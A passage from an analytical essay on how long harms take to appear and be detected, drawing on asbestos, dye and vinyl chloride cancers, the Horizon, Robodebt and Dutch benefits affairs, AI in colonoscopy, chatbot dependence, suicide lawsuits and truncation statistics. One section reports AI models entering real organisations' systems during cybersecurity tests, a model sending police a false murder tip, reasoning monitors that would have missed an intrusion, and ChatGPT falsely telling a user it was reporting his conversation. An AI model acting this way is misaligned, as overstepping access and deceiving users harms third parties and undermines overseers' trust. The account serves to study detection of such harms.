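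Peto and colleagues explain the steep rise by supposing that a cell must go through several rare changes before it becomes cancerous. Each change is about equally likely in any year, but cells that have already gone through the early ones accumulate. Few cases appear in the first decade, perhaps partly because a tumour needs time to grow large enough for a doctor to find. Age itself made little difference to the rate, but a man first exposed at 20 had a lifetime risk of about 15%, compared with 3% for a man first exposed at 40, because the older man had fewer years left in which to fall ill.

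Lung cancer caused by the same dust follows a different course. Peto and colleagues note that after intense exposure in middle age, the extra risk of lung cancer rises sharply within about ten years. Among Korean patients, however, the average latency was longer for lung cancer than for mesothelioma. Most lung cancers occur in old age, whatever their cause, so a long average latency among patients is compatible with a risk that rises soon after exposure.

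The hazard formula also helps explain why registries disagree. Suppose a whole workforce starts in the same year, mesothelioma stays uncommon and nobody dies of anything else. Under the second formula, the total number of cases grows with the cube of the time beyond ten years. Researchers who stop counting after 30 years will find a median latency of 26 years. If they continue to 50 years, the median will be 42, and only one in eight of their cases will have appeared by year 30. The typical delay therefore depends on how long they keep counting. In practice, death from other causes ends the count, which probably explains why the Dutch delays lack the long upper tail that Sartwell found for infections.

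Assuming that the hazard keeps rising is risky. In an earlier study, Berry had used the 84 mesothelioma deaths known among Wittenoom men by 1986 to predict how many would follow. A simple power curve with an exponent of 3.5 predicted 425 more by the end of 2008, twice the 213 that occurred. A model in which the lungs clear 15% of the fibres each year predicted exactly 213. But a study of lung tissue had put the clearance rate at only 9%, so the model may have matched the total partly for the wrong reason. Berry and colleagues found that the rate seemed to level off 40 to 50 years after first exposure. Even so, 74 men died in the last eight years of the study, compared with the 63 predicted by the clearance model.

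Researchers also disagree about whether heavier exposure shortens the delay. Bianchi and Bianchi think it does. The insulation workers they studied had a mean latency of 34.8 years, compared with 48.7 for shipbuilders and 55.3 for seafarers, although there were only 11 insulation workers. In Peto's formula, the dose affects only *b*, which raises the rate by the same proportion in every year. A heavily exposed group would then have more cases and an earlier first case, but much the same spread of latencies.

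The Wittenoom data fit Peto's account better. Mesothelioma of the chest reached a rate of 200 per 100,000 workers a year after about 21 years in the most exposed group and after 32 to 42 years in the least exposed. But the share of these cancers that appeared within 25 years was 18% in the first group and 11% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. If a harm from AI followed the same pattern, analysts would see it first among the heaviest users, even if it developed no faster in them than in others.

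### Shorter delays

Other occupational diseases can appear much sooner. Silicosis, lung scarring caused by silica dust, usually takes more than ten years to develop, but it has appeared sooner in people who cut engineered stone, a kitchen-worktop material that can be over 90% silica. Some popcorn factory workers have developed severe lung damage from diacetyl, a butter flavouring, within a few years of starting the job.

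The US World Trade Center Health Program needed a common scale for cancers. It treats people who breathed the dust and smoke of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it has to decide which cancers came too soon afterwards for that exposure to have caused them. Its administrator, Howard (2012), in *Minimum Latency & Types or Categories of Cancer*, set a minimum latency for each group. The version of January 2015 used these values:

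| Cancer | Minimum latency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, lymphoma and related blood cancers | 0.4 years (146 days) | Models of radiation risk |
| Other childhood cancers | 1 year | National Academy of Sciences |
| Thyroid cancer | 2.5 years | Models of radiation risk |
| Other solid cancers | 4 years | Models of radiation risk |
| Mesothelioma | 11 years | 1,105 observed cases |

The WTC Health Program, which revised its *Policies and Procedures* in March 2025, requires no minimum time between exposure and onset for new disorders of the airways and digestive tract.

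In the radiation models behind this table, leukaemia can appear about ten times sooner than a solid tumour. The figures are minimums rather than typical delays, because Howard chose the shortest estimate when statistical models disagreed, to give patients the benefit of the doubt. The shortest delays that doctors have observed for particular causes are mostly longer. For lung cancer, Howard cites 5 years from chromium, 9 from soot and 19 from asbestos. Even a generous minimum excludes some people, and families of victims whose cancers appeared early have asked the programme to drop the four-year rule, according to EHN's *Families push for cancer benefits decades after 9/11 exposure*.

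The shortest recorded delay can only fall as researchers collect more cases. For bladder cancer in dye workers, it fell from nine years in *Aniline Dyes and Tumours of the Bladder* (1904) to four in a later study that Howard cites. For mesothelioma, Howard used a minimum of 11 years, but one of the Korean patients developed it after 8, and *The Significance of Short Latency in Mesothelioma for Attribution of Causation* lists a registry with a case at 3.5. Some of these short delays may be mistakes. Huh and colleagues suggest that such patients may have been exposed to asbestos earlier without knowing it, or may carry a mutation that makes them more susceptible. Mesothelioma also has a background rate, which Ross puts at one or two cases per million people a year, so a few people will develop it by coincidence soon after starting a job with asbestos.

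### Vinyl chloride and the dye works

In January 1974 B.F. Goodrich told US health officials that three men from its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, in the liver. The men had made the plastic PVC from vinyl chloride gas. As with DES, a handful of cases was enough to implicate the chemical, because this liver cancer strikes only a few dozen Americans a year. By the end of the year, doctors had found more cases at other PVC plants, and US regulators had decided to cut the permitted concentration of the gas from 500 parts per million to 1.

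Most of the delay in Louisville was latency, which Howard puts at 12 years or more for this cancer. The first diagnosis at the plant came in 1967, so the detection lag was between six and seven years.

Bladder cancer in dye workers took far longer to explain, although the Frankfurt surgeon Ludwig Rehn suspected the cause in 1895, when he described cases among men who made the dye fuchsine. The International Labour Office made the disease the subject of its first publication, according to *A First Publication by the International Labour Office* (1921). The cause was hard to establish because bladder cancer also occurs in men who have never been near a dye works, the workers handled many chemicals, and some had changed jobs or retired by the time they fell ill.

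The British chemical industry eventually paid for a statistical investigation by Robert Case, who published the results with colleagues in 1954. Case used firms' employment records to list the men who had worked with the suspect chemicals. He then compared the number of bladder cancer deaths among them with the number expected from national death rates.

Because the records gave each man's job, Case could also separate one chemical from another. He traced the tumours to benzidine and two forms of naphthylamine, all used in making dyes. Doctors had blamed "aniline" for half a century, but he found no evidence against aniline itself. Badger's *Miscellaneous Chemical Carcinogens* gives the average delays from these surveys as 16 years for 2-naphthylamine, about the same for benzidine, and 22 years for 1-naphthylamine. In some groups, one man in five could expect to develop a tumour.

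British firms generally stopped using the main chemicals responsible for industrial bladder cancer after 1950, and the government recognised it as an industrial disease in 1953. But Parkes (1975), in *Industrial bladder cancer*, complained that new cases were still appearing some 80 years after the first reports, and blamed the long latency for leaving a very large number of people at risk.

### What payrolls made possible

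Researchers needed only a name, a job and two dates from payrolls to find former workers decades later and count how many had died of each cause. Employers kept these records to pay wages, and probably few expected them to have a medical use.

*First and subsequent asbestos exposures* (Pira, Pelucchi and colleagues, 2007) covers 1,966 people who had worked for one Italian asbestos company between 1946 and 1984. By 2004, 68 had died of mesothelioma, compared with 1.6 expected. A doctor might have noticed that excess without a list of the company's workers. Another 109 had died of lung cancer, compared with 35 expected, but no single one of those deaths would have pointed to asbestos. This harder-to-notice harm was slightly larger, with about 74 extra deaths from lung cancer compared with 66 from mesothelioma.

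Payrolls were especially valuable at Wittenoom, where three-quarters of the employees stayed for less than a year and many were migrants. Berry and colleagues started from the company's records and those of a miners' benevolent fund, then searched death and cancer registers across Australia. They traced 91% of the 1,047 workers born in Italy, including 304 who had returned there. Only one survey measured the dust, but estimates based on that survey and on each person's job and length of service were good enough to show that the cancer rate rose with exposure.

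Without such a list, researchers have to reconstruct each patient's past. In Trieste, some of the factories had closed decades earlier, and Bianchi and Bianchi compare the task to industrial archaeology. They could calculate a latency for only 552 of their 811 patients. In Korea, So and colleagues left out 405 people with asbestosis, more than a quarter of the total, because their exposure histories were unclear.

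Old medical records can also show how long a harm went unnoticed. Doctors in Trieste first recognised mesothelioma among shipyard workers in 1972 and 1973. Because the hospital had kept its post-mortem reports from 1944 to 1966, researchers could later search them, and they found cases from the 1940s and 1950s. The detection lag was therefore at least 12 years.

After a disaster that exposes the public, there may be no payroll to show who was exposed, so someone has to list those people before they scatter. New York enrolled volunteers in a health registry in 2003 and 2004, two to three years after the September 11 attacks, and still sends them surveys. Congress has extended the treatment programme until 2090, according to the WTC Health Program's *Member Handbook*, so eligible members' yearly check-ups could continue until 89 years after the attacks.

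An exposure record could identify the people exposed to an AI system, as a payroll identifies exposed workers. But payrolls miss people who were exposed indirectly, a gap that Parikh and colleagues also warn of in platform logs. The Trieste and Monfalcone patients included 34 women who were exposed to asbestos at home while washing their relatives' work clothes, and researchers could not have found them through shipyard payrolls.

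## Delays observed so far with AI and automated decisions

AI has no equivalent of the asbestos payrolls. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so nobody can yet have observed harms from it that take much more than four years to appear. Few cases have usable dates, and those cases differ widely. In most of them, the harm came quickly, but people were slow to notice or admit it.

### Acts found in old logs

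On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and that by 24 July it had found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Each model was attempting a hacking exercise on a fictional network and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

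The earliest of these intrusions happened in April and went unnoticed for three to four months. The search that found it took a day. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

The search also missed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, because the AI agent Anthropic used to pick out transcripts worth reading had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

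On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police had the tip all along, but their system had marked it as spam and no investigator saw it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

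| Act | Found | Time from act to discovery | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, January 2026 | August 2026 | 6–8 months | After 31 August 2026 |
| Earliest of the three intrusions, April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 3–4 months | 30 July 2026 |
| False police tip, 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | 9 October 2026 |

These were delays in detection, because any damage the models did happened during the run itself. For the police tip, detection took 72 of the 83 days between the act and the public report. Anthropic could have found any of these acts within hours if someone had been reading the logs as they came in, and it lists real-time monitoring among the measures that would have helped.

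The searches worked only because the transcripts still existed. If Anthropic had kept them only for the AI Act's six-month minimum, the January transcript would have been gone before anyone looked for it in August.

Working out why the models behaved this way took longer than finding the incidents. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, since the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after researchers reran Claude Mythos 5, the model behind one of the three intrusions, from points partway through its transcript with the evidence edited. Stronger hints that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, but has not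 found a single root cause in the training. The experiment required a working copy of the model as well as the old transcript.

A search of saved logs can miss an incident recorded in them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to the same conclusion as the model, that nothing real was at stake.

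### Horizon

The cases of harm from automated decisions whose timing is best documented mostly involve software that did not use machine learning. They are still useful here because the people harmed, like the care worker in the invented case, faced an institution that trusted its software's output.

In about September 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The system at times showed shortfalls that did not exist. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered this problem before the rollout, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), and branch managers began to complain almost as soon as they started using the system. The Post Office nevertheless prosecuted managers and their staff in England and Wales between 2000 and 2013 based on Horizon data, which it presented as wholly reliable. Hundreds of people were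 wrongly convicted, and thousands were held responsible for losses that had never occurred.

Computer Weekly published the first press report, on seven of the managers, in May 2009. Some 555 claimants eventually sued, and on 16 December 2019 the High Court accepted in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. Computer Weekly reported that the judge likened the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the Earth is flat.

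About twenty years passed between the first complaints and an authoritative finding, and nearly all of that time was spent on attribution. The latency was small, because a manager whose accounts came up short knew it at the next balance, though bankruptcy or prison might follow much later. The signal also came early, since the complaints were evidence of a fault. The organisation best placed to establish the cause was demanding money from the people who complained.

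Horizon's audit store recorded every keystroke in a branch and could have settled many disputes, but the Post Office usually relied on summary data from a separate system. In October 2012 those summaries indicated that the manager of a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, had reversed a customer's phone-bill payment of £76.09. He denied it and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit record and found that the manager had not reversed the payment. The judge could see no sensible reason for failing to consult this record in a serious dispute. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the charge discouraged people from asking.

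According to *Email from Steven Browell to Chris Breen and Chris Morris*, the contract set a seven-year retention period for this record, and since 2014 the Post Office and Fujitsu have agreed each year to keep the data for another year. Without these extensions, the store would have held nothing from before December 2012 by the day of the judgment, and the data behind most of the prosecutions would have been lost. The Post Office cannot access records of all the money that managers handed over to cover the false shortfalls, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office can't access records of all money paid to it*. Those sums are the information a compensation scheme most needs.

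The response lag for Horizon has not ended. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024. In July 2025 the chair of the Post Office made an unequivocal apology (Post Office, 2025). A year later the head of the public inquiry was still some months from finishing the last five volumes of his report (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). By then Horizon had been in use for almost 27 years.

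### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which recovered welfare overpayments, became largely automatic in 2016. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare agency. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 between July and December, lose the job, and then truthfully report no income while on benefits until June. The formula would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, so the person would seem to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. People often had to find payslips several years old to disprove the debt.

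The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. By December 2016, when the agency was sending around 20,000 letters a week, the Australian press was widely reporting complaints. Ministers defended the scheme for nearly three more years. On 27 November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million.

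In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 to 2019 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. But many of the families came under suspicion because investigators distrusted their childminding agency, and the damage was so great because officials and courts read the law as requiring families to repay everything for a small error. The model played some part in the harm, but nobody has been able to say how much.

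Parents who used one agency in the Eindhoven area lost their benefits in 2014 and objected that year. In March 2017 a lawyer inside the tax authority wrote that it had treated them wrongly and should compensate them, but her memo became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in August 2017. The government began to admit the injustice in 2019. That year, some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

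| Affair | First complaints | Official acceptance | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Late 1999 or soon after | High Court judgment, December 2019 | About 20 |
| Robodebt | 2016 | Federal Court orders, November 2019 | About 3 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014, for the Eindhoven group | First admissions 2019, cabinet resigns January 2021 | 5–7 |

In all three cases, someone at the institution or its supplier knew of the problem long before the public admission. With Horizon and Robodebt, someone knew before the system went live.

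Robodebt probably ended sooner than the Horizon scandal because anyone could check its formula by hand. Its fault was the same in every case, so a single test case was enough to expose it. Horizon's faults were intermittent, so each disputed shortfall needed its own investigation, using records that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. Modern AI systems are more like Horizon because their errors are irregular and outsiders can rarely reconstruct them without the operator's logs.

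The victims in these cases also received letters demanding money, which are hard to overlook, so the cases are weak evidence of how long a harm takes to surface when nobody contacts its victims.

### Skill loss in endoscopy

One such harm may have occurred in Polish hospitals. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer over many years. Software can now mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who get used to this help become worse at finding adenomas without it.

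Four centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, in which the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared only the colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the software was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjusting for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

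If the drop was real and applied to all 648 patients, doctors missed adenomas that they would previously have found in about 39 people. Their doctors told them that the examination was clear, so they could not have known, and a few of them might develop cancer ten years later as a result.

The study cannot show that the software caused the drop, because it compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres' workload nearly doubled, from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those that used AI. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months before. Lost skill alone would not obviously explain that, since the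 software was there to compensate for it. A change in workload or in the kind of patient could lower detection rates both with and without the software.

The cause of the fall in the detection rate is less clear than its timing. The rate fell within three months, and the last examination took place in March 2022, but the results did not appear until August 2025, about 41 months later. Most of the delay therefore came from analysing and publishing data that hospitals already had. A hospital that tracked each doctor's unaided detection rate every month could have seen a fall of this size in the spring of 2022, though it would have needed to pool several doctors' results to distinguish the fall from chance. It would also have needed to keep doing some colonoscopies without AI, because doctors' unaided performance can't be measured once every examination uses the software.

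### Chatbot dependence

Dependence on a chatbot builds up over time, so the delay before harm surfaces should matter more here. The best studies so far have followed people for about a month.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. These assignments made only modest differences. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much time to spend, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

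*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports a later trial in which researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned about 3,500 people to different versions. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Addiction researchers describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less. A month of use brought no measurable benefit to emotional health. Because assignment was random, this trial is better evidence of cause than the earlier study's link between heavy use and loneliness.

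Attachment can therefore start to grow within weeks. How often it becomes harmful and how long that takes are unknown because neither trial could show what happens after six months or two years of daily use.

Individual cases can surface much sooner if the user keeps the conversation. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian, came to believe over nearly a month of talking to ChatGPT that he had made discoveries on which the world's safety depended. After he realised this was false, he gave his transcripts, more than a million words, to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Adler (2025) published his analysis that October in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the messages ChatGPT had sent to Brooks.

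Brooks had tried to raise the alarm himself by telling ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. The chatbot replied that it was passing the conversation on for internal review, but it was not. This way of losing a warning seems to be new, since a drug cannot tell a patient that it has reported its own side effects. Reports that do reach a human may still wait, because the small OpenAI team that reads disturbing chats cannot keep up with them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

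### Lawsuits over suicides

Several families have sued chatbot companies after the suicide of a child. Their complaints contain some of the few published dates for estimating how long harms from AI take to come to light.

| Lawsuit | First use | Death | Lawsuit filed | First use to death | Death to lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | April 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 | 10 months | 8 months |
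| Colorado case against Character Technologies | August 2023 | November 2023 | September 2025 | 3 months | 22 months |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | September 2024 | April 2025 | August 2025 | 7 months | 4 months |

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented personalities. The three young people were between 13 and 16 years old.

The companies have disputed that their products caused these deaths, and no court has decided the question. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases, including the first two in the table, which leaves causation undecided. The dates in the third column are certain, but the intervals before them are latencies only if the chatbot contributed to the death. The intervals also depend on which use of the chatbot they are counted from. The boy in the Raine case first asked for help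 with schoolwork, and the conversations at issue came months later, so counting from those conversations would give a shorter delay.

Teenage suicide has many causes and long predates chatbots, so a death alone doesn't show that a product was involved. These families suspected a chatbot because they or the police found conversations with it on the child's phone or account. A family that could not unlock the phone, or whose child had deleted the chats, might never have made the connection. The table would omit any such cases.

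The Colorado lawsuit came almost two years after the death and eleven months after the Florida mother's case, *Garcia*, became international news. Publicity about one case can prompt other families to reexamine an older one, as one patient's mention of DES prompted the doctors in Boston to reexamine earlier cases.

### Flaws in software

Software security comes closest to providing a true distribution of delays. Version control stores every change to a program along with its date, so when programmers fix a security flaw years later, researchers can look up when the faulty lines were added and calculate how long the flaw lasted.

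It is hard to date when a flaw was introduced, because a fix often alters lines written at different times, some of which may have had nothing to do with the flaw. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, used the most recent of these dates, which gives a minimum age. By that measure, a third of the flaws they studied were more than three years old when fixed. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, combined the dates into an estimate that can be wrong for a single flaw but is accurate on average over many. They found a mean lifetime of about four years across large open-source projects, ranging from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the web.

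The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as happens when a flaw has the same chance of being found each year it survives. A mean lifetime of four years implies that this chance is about 22% a year, that half of the flaws last less than 2.8 years, and that one in ten lasts more than 9.2. For OpenSSL, the same calculation gives a median of 4.9 years, with one flaw in ten lasting more than 16.

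Unlike mesothelioma, which needs time to develop, a software flaw is complete on the day a programmer writes it, and its lifetime depends only on when somebody looks in the right place. The same is true of the Claude intrusions and of the fault in the invented benefit model, which existed from the first day of screening. More searching directly shortens the delay for faults of this kind. It can also make the recorded delays longer for a while, since a thorough search finds the oldest flaws along with the new ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of flaws at repair had been rising as the code itself grew older.

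Developers can often use version control to find out when a flaw was introduced, even if they can't tell whether it harmed anyone. A programmer added the Heartbleed flaw to OpenSSL on 31 December 2011, and it became public 27 months later, on 7 April 2014. During that time an attacker could have used it to read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of a large share of the world's web servers. Ordinary server logs did not record such requests, so most operators could never find out whether anyone had done this.

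## Why early cases make the delay look too short

In the three lawsuits over suicides, the deaths came between 3 and 10 months after the first use of the chatbot. These cases are weak evidence that chatbots usually do harm quickly, because ChatGPT is only about four years old. Any harm from it observed so far must have appeared within that time, even if most of the harm takes twenty years. The same right truncation shortened the recorded delays for recent drugs and for mesothelioma in Korea.

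Suppose the latencies of a product's harms follow an exponential distribution, as the lifetimes of software flaws roughly do, with a mean of five years. If everyone started using the product on the same day four years ago, 55% of the eventual cases have appeared by now, and their average latency is 1.7 years. An analyst could not tell from those cases that the rest are missing.

An analyst with a list of all the users can see how many have gone four years without harm, and can account for them with the Kaplan-Meier method, which Lasser and colleagues applied to drugs. Statisticians call such data right-censored. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing right censoring with right truncation, where people enter the data only once the harm has happened. Data from lawsuits,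 incident databases and reports of drug reactions are all right-truncated, and a record of everyone exposed would make them right-censored instead.

Ignoring truncation can make the estimated delay much too short. In *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014) examined 64 French cases of lymphoma in patients who had taken anti-TNF drugs, which treat rheumatoid arthritis and similar diseases. Ignoring truncation shortened the estimated average delay by at least 58 weeks. They also simulated reactions with exponential delays. When the observation period was long enough to catch only a quarter of the delays, the uncorrected estimate of how fast the reaction occurred was about eleven times the true value.

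### Growth in use

A product that has been on sale for decades can still give a misleading average if its use is growing, because most of its users are then recent ones. Let *P*(*s*) be the number of people first exposed at time *s* who will eventually be harmed, and let *f*(*t*) be the latency density, which gives the relative frequency of each latency *t*. The cases that appear now with a latency of *t* come from people first exposed *t* years ago, so their number is proportional to

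*P*(now − *t*) × *f*(*t*)

If the number of new users grows at a constant rate *r*, then *P*(now − *t*) equals *P*(now) × exp(−*rt*). The factor *P*(now) is the same for every latency, so it drops out when we rescale the curve to add up to one. The latencies in today's cases therefore follow

*f*(*t*) × exp(−*rt*), rescaled

Park, Sun and colleagues (2020) derive this result for epidemics in *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*, but it applies to any delay between two events. If use doubles every year, *r* is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Then 32 times as many people are starting now as started five years ago, so five-year latencies are underrepresented by a factor of 32.

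If latencies are exponential with a mean of five years, *f*(*t*) is proportional to exp(−0.2*t*). Multiplying by exp(−0.693*t*) gives another exponential, with a mean of 1/(0.2 + 0.693), or about 1.1 years. If the growth has gone on for a long time, this is the mean latency both for today's cases and for all cases seen so far.

The exponential distribution describes many slow harms poorly, because it makes the first year the most common time for harm to appear. A gamma distribution can peak later, with few very early cases. It has a shape *k* and a rate *λ*, and its mean is *k*/*λ*. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2019) shows that growth at rate *r* leaves the shape unchanged and adds *r* to *λ*. With a shape of 2 and a true mean of five years, the rate rises from 0.4 to 1.093 and the observed mean is 1.8 years.

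| True distribution, mean 5 years | Average latency in the cases so far | Share of eventual cases among people already exposed that have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (gamma with shape 1) | 1.1 years | 22% |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 1.8 years | 13% |
| Gamma, shape 4 | 2.7 years | 8% |

When the distribution of delays has a more pronounced hump, the average delay in early cases is less misleading, but more of the harm is still to come. With a shape parameter of 4, about eleven more people who have already been exposed will be harmed for every case seen so far.

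These figures assume that use has been doubling for much longer than the harm takes to appear. For a product launched only four years ago, the average delay among cases so far would be even shorter, about 10 months in the exponential example. Delays like those in the lawsuits would therefore be unsurprising whether the true average was one year or five.

### The incubation period of AIDS

Epidemiologists made this error, and partly corrected it, when they tried to measure how long people infected with HIV took to develop AIDS. In the early 1980s doctors could date a diagnosis of AIDS but usually not the infection, except when the patient had caught the virus from a blood transfusion, because hospitals had recorded the date. The US Centers for Disease Control collected these transfusion cases. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* reanalyses the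 data to 1986, which cover 295 patients: 34 children under five, 120 people aged 5 to 59, and 141 older people.

Everyone in the data already had AIDS. The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software for truncated data, points out that anyone in the data infected since January 1983 had at most three and a half years to fall ill before the records closed in June 1986. Longer incubation periods could not appear in that group.

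In 1986 Kung-Jong Lui and colleagues applied a statistical model to transfusion cases and estimated that the mean incubation period of AIDS was 4.5 years, with wide confidence limits. *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion* (Medley, Anderson and Cox, 1987) put the mean at 8.2 years for people aged 5 to 59, 5.5 years for older patients and 2.0 years for young children. Part of the increase may come from separating the age groups, but even the figure for older patients was above the earlier estimate.

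Other kinds of data pointed to a longer delay. In *A model-based estimate of the mean incubation period for AIDS* (1988), Lui, Darrow and Rutherford estimated a mean of 7.8 years, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.2 to 15.0, using 84 homosexual and bisexual men whose blood tests showed the year of infection. In *Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989), Bacchetti and Moss used what was known about when the city's gay men had caught the virus and when they had developed AIDS to estimate a median delay of 9.8 years. The same method could work for AI if someone had monthly counts of a product's new users and of the harms it caused, even without knowing which user suffered which harm.

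Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989) returned to the transfusion cases in *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment* and showed why the estimates were so unstable. The cases alone were not enough to estimate the percentiles of the delay or the total number of people infected, because a few infections with a short delay can produce the same cases to date as many infections with a long delay.

Roberts and Dangerfield (1991), in *System Dynamics and Statistics*, showed how much this mattered. They fitted four distributions to the same 2,093 usable cases among adults and teenagers, reported up to 1990. With each distribution, they estimated how many transfusions had passed on the virus by the end of March 1985, when American blood banks had begun screening.

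| Assumed shape | Mean incubation period | Misfit (lower is better) | Infected transfusions by March 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 8.9 years | 3,315 | 2,016 |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 19.8 years | 3,334 | 3,506 |
| Gamma, shape 3 | 10.9 years | 3,436 | 1,890 |
| Normal | 14.3 years | 4,250 | 8,715 |

The Weibull distribution, another flexible curve for waiting times, fitted almost exactly as well as a gamma distribution with a mean more than twice as long. Roberts and Dangerfield leaned towards the longer delays because 1,986 infected transfusions had already led to reported cases. The gamma distribution with shape 3 implied fewer infections than that in total, and the Weibull implied barely more.

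The shorter estimates turned out to be more accurate, although the first corrected estimate was still too short and some of the later ones were too long. Among people followed from a known date of infection, before effective treatment, the median time to AIDS was 11.0 years for those infected at ages 15 to 24 and 7.7 years for those infected at ages 45 to 54.

### What a correction needs

The usual correction accounts for the longest latency that could have been observed in each person. Suppose someone began using a chatbot 12 months ago and the harm appeared after 8 months. That person could be in the data only if the latency was under 12 months, so the analyst divides the probability density of an 8-month latency, *f*(8), by the probability of any latency up to 12 months, *F*(12). The analyst does this for every case and chooses the distribution that makes the whole set most probable. This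 removes the bias if the assumed shape of the distribution is right and there are enough cases.

This requires a date of first exposure for each person, and a vague date can make the delay look too long. *BETS* (2020), a reanalysis of early COVID-19 cases exported from Wuhan, found that ignoring truncation had made earlier estimates of the incubation period too short, while ignoring the epidemic's growth had made them too long. Many of the travellers could have caught the virus on any day of a long stay. When infections are growing, infection is more likely on the later days of a stay, so treating every day as equally likely places it too early. The same error would arise for a user who remembers only that they started using a chatbot some time in 2025.

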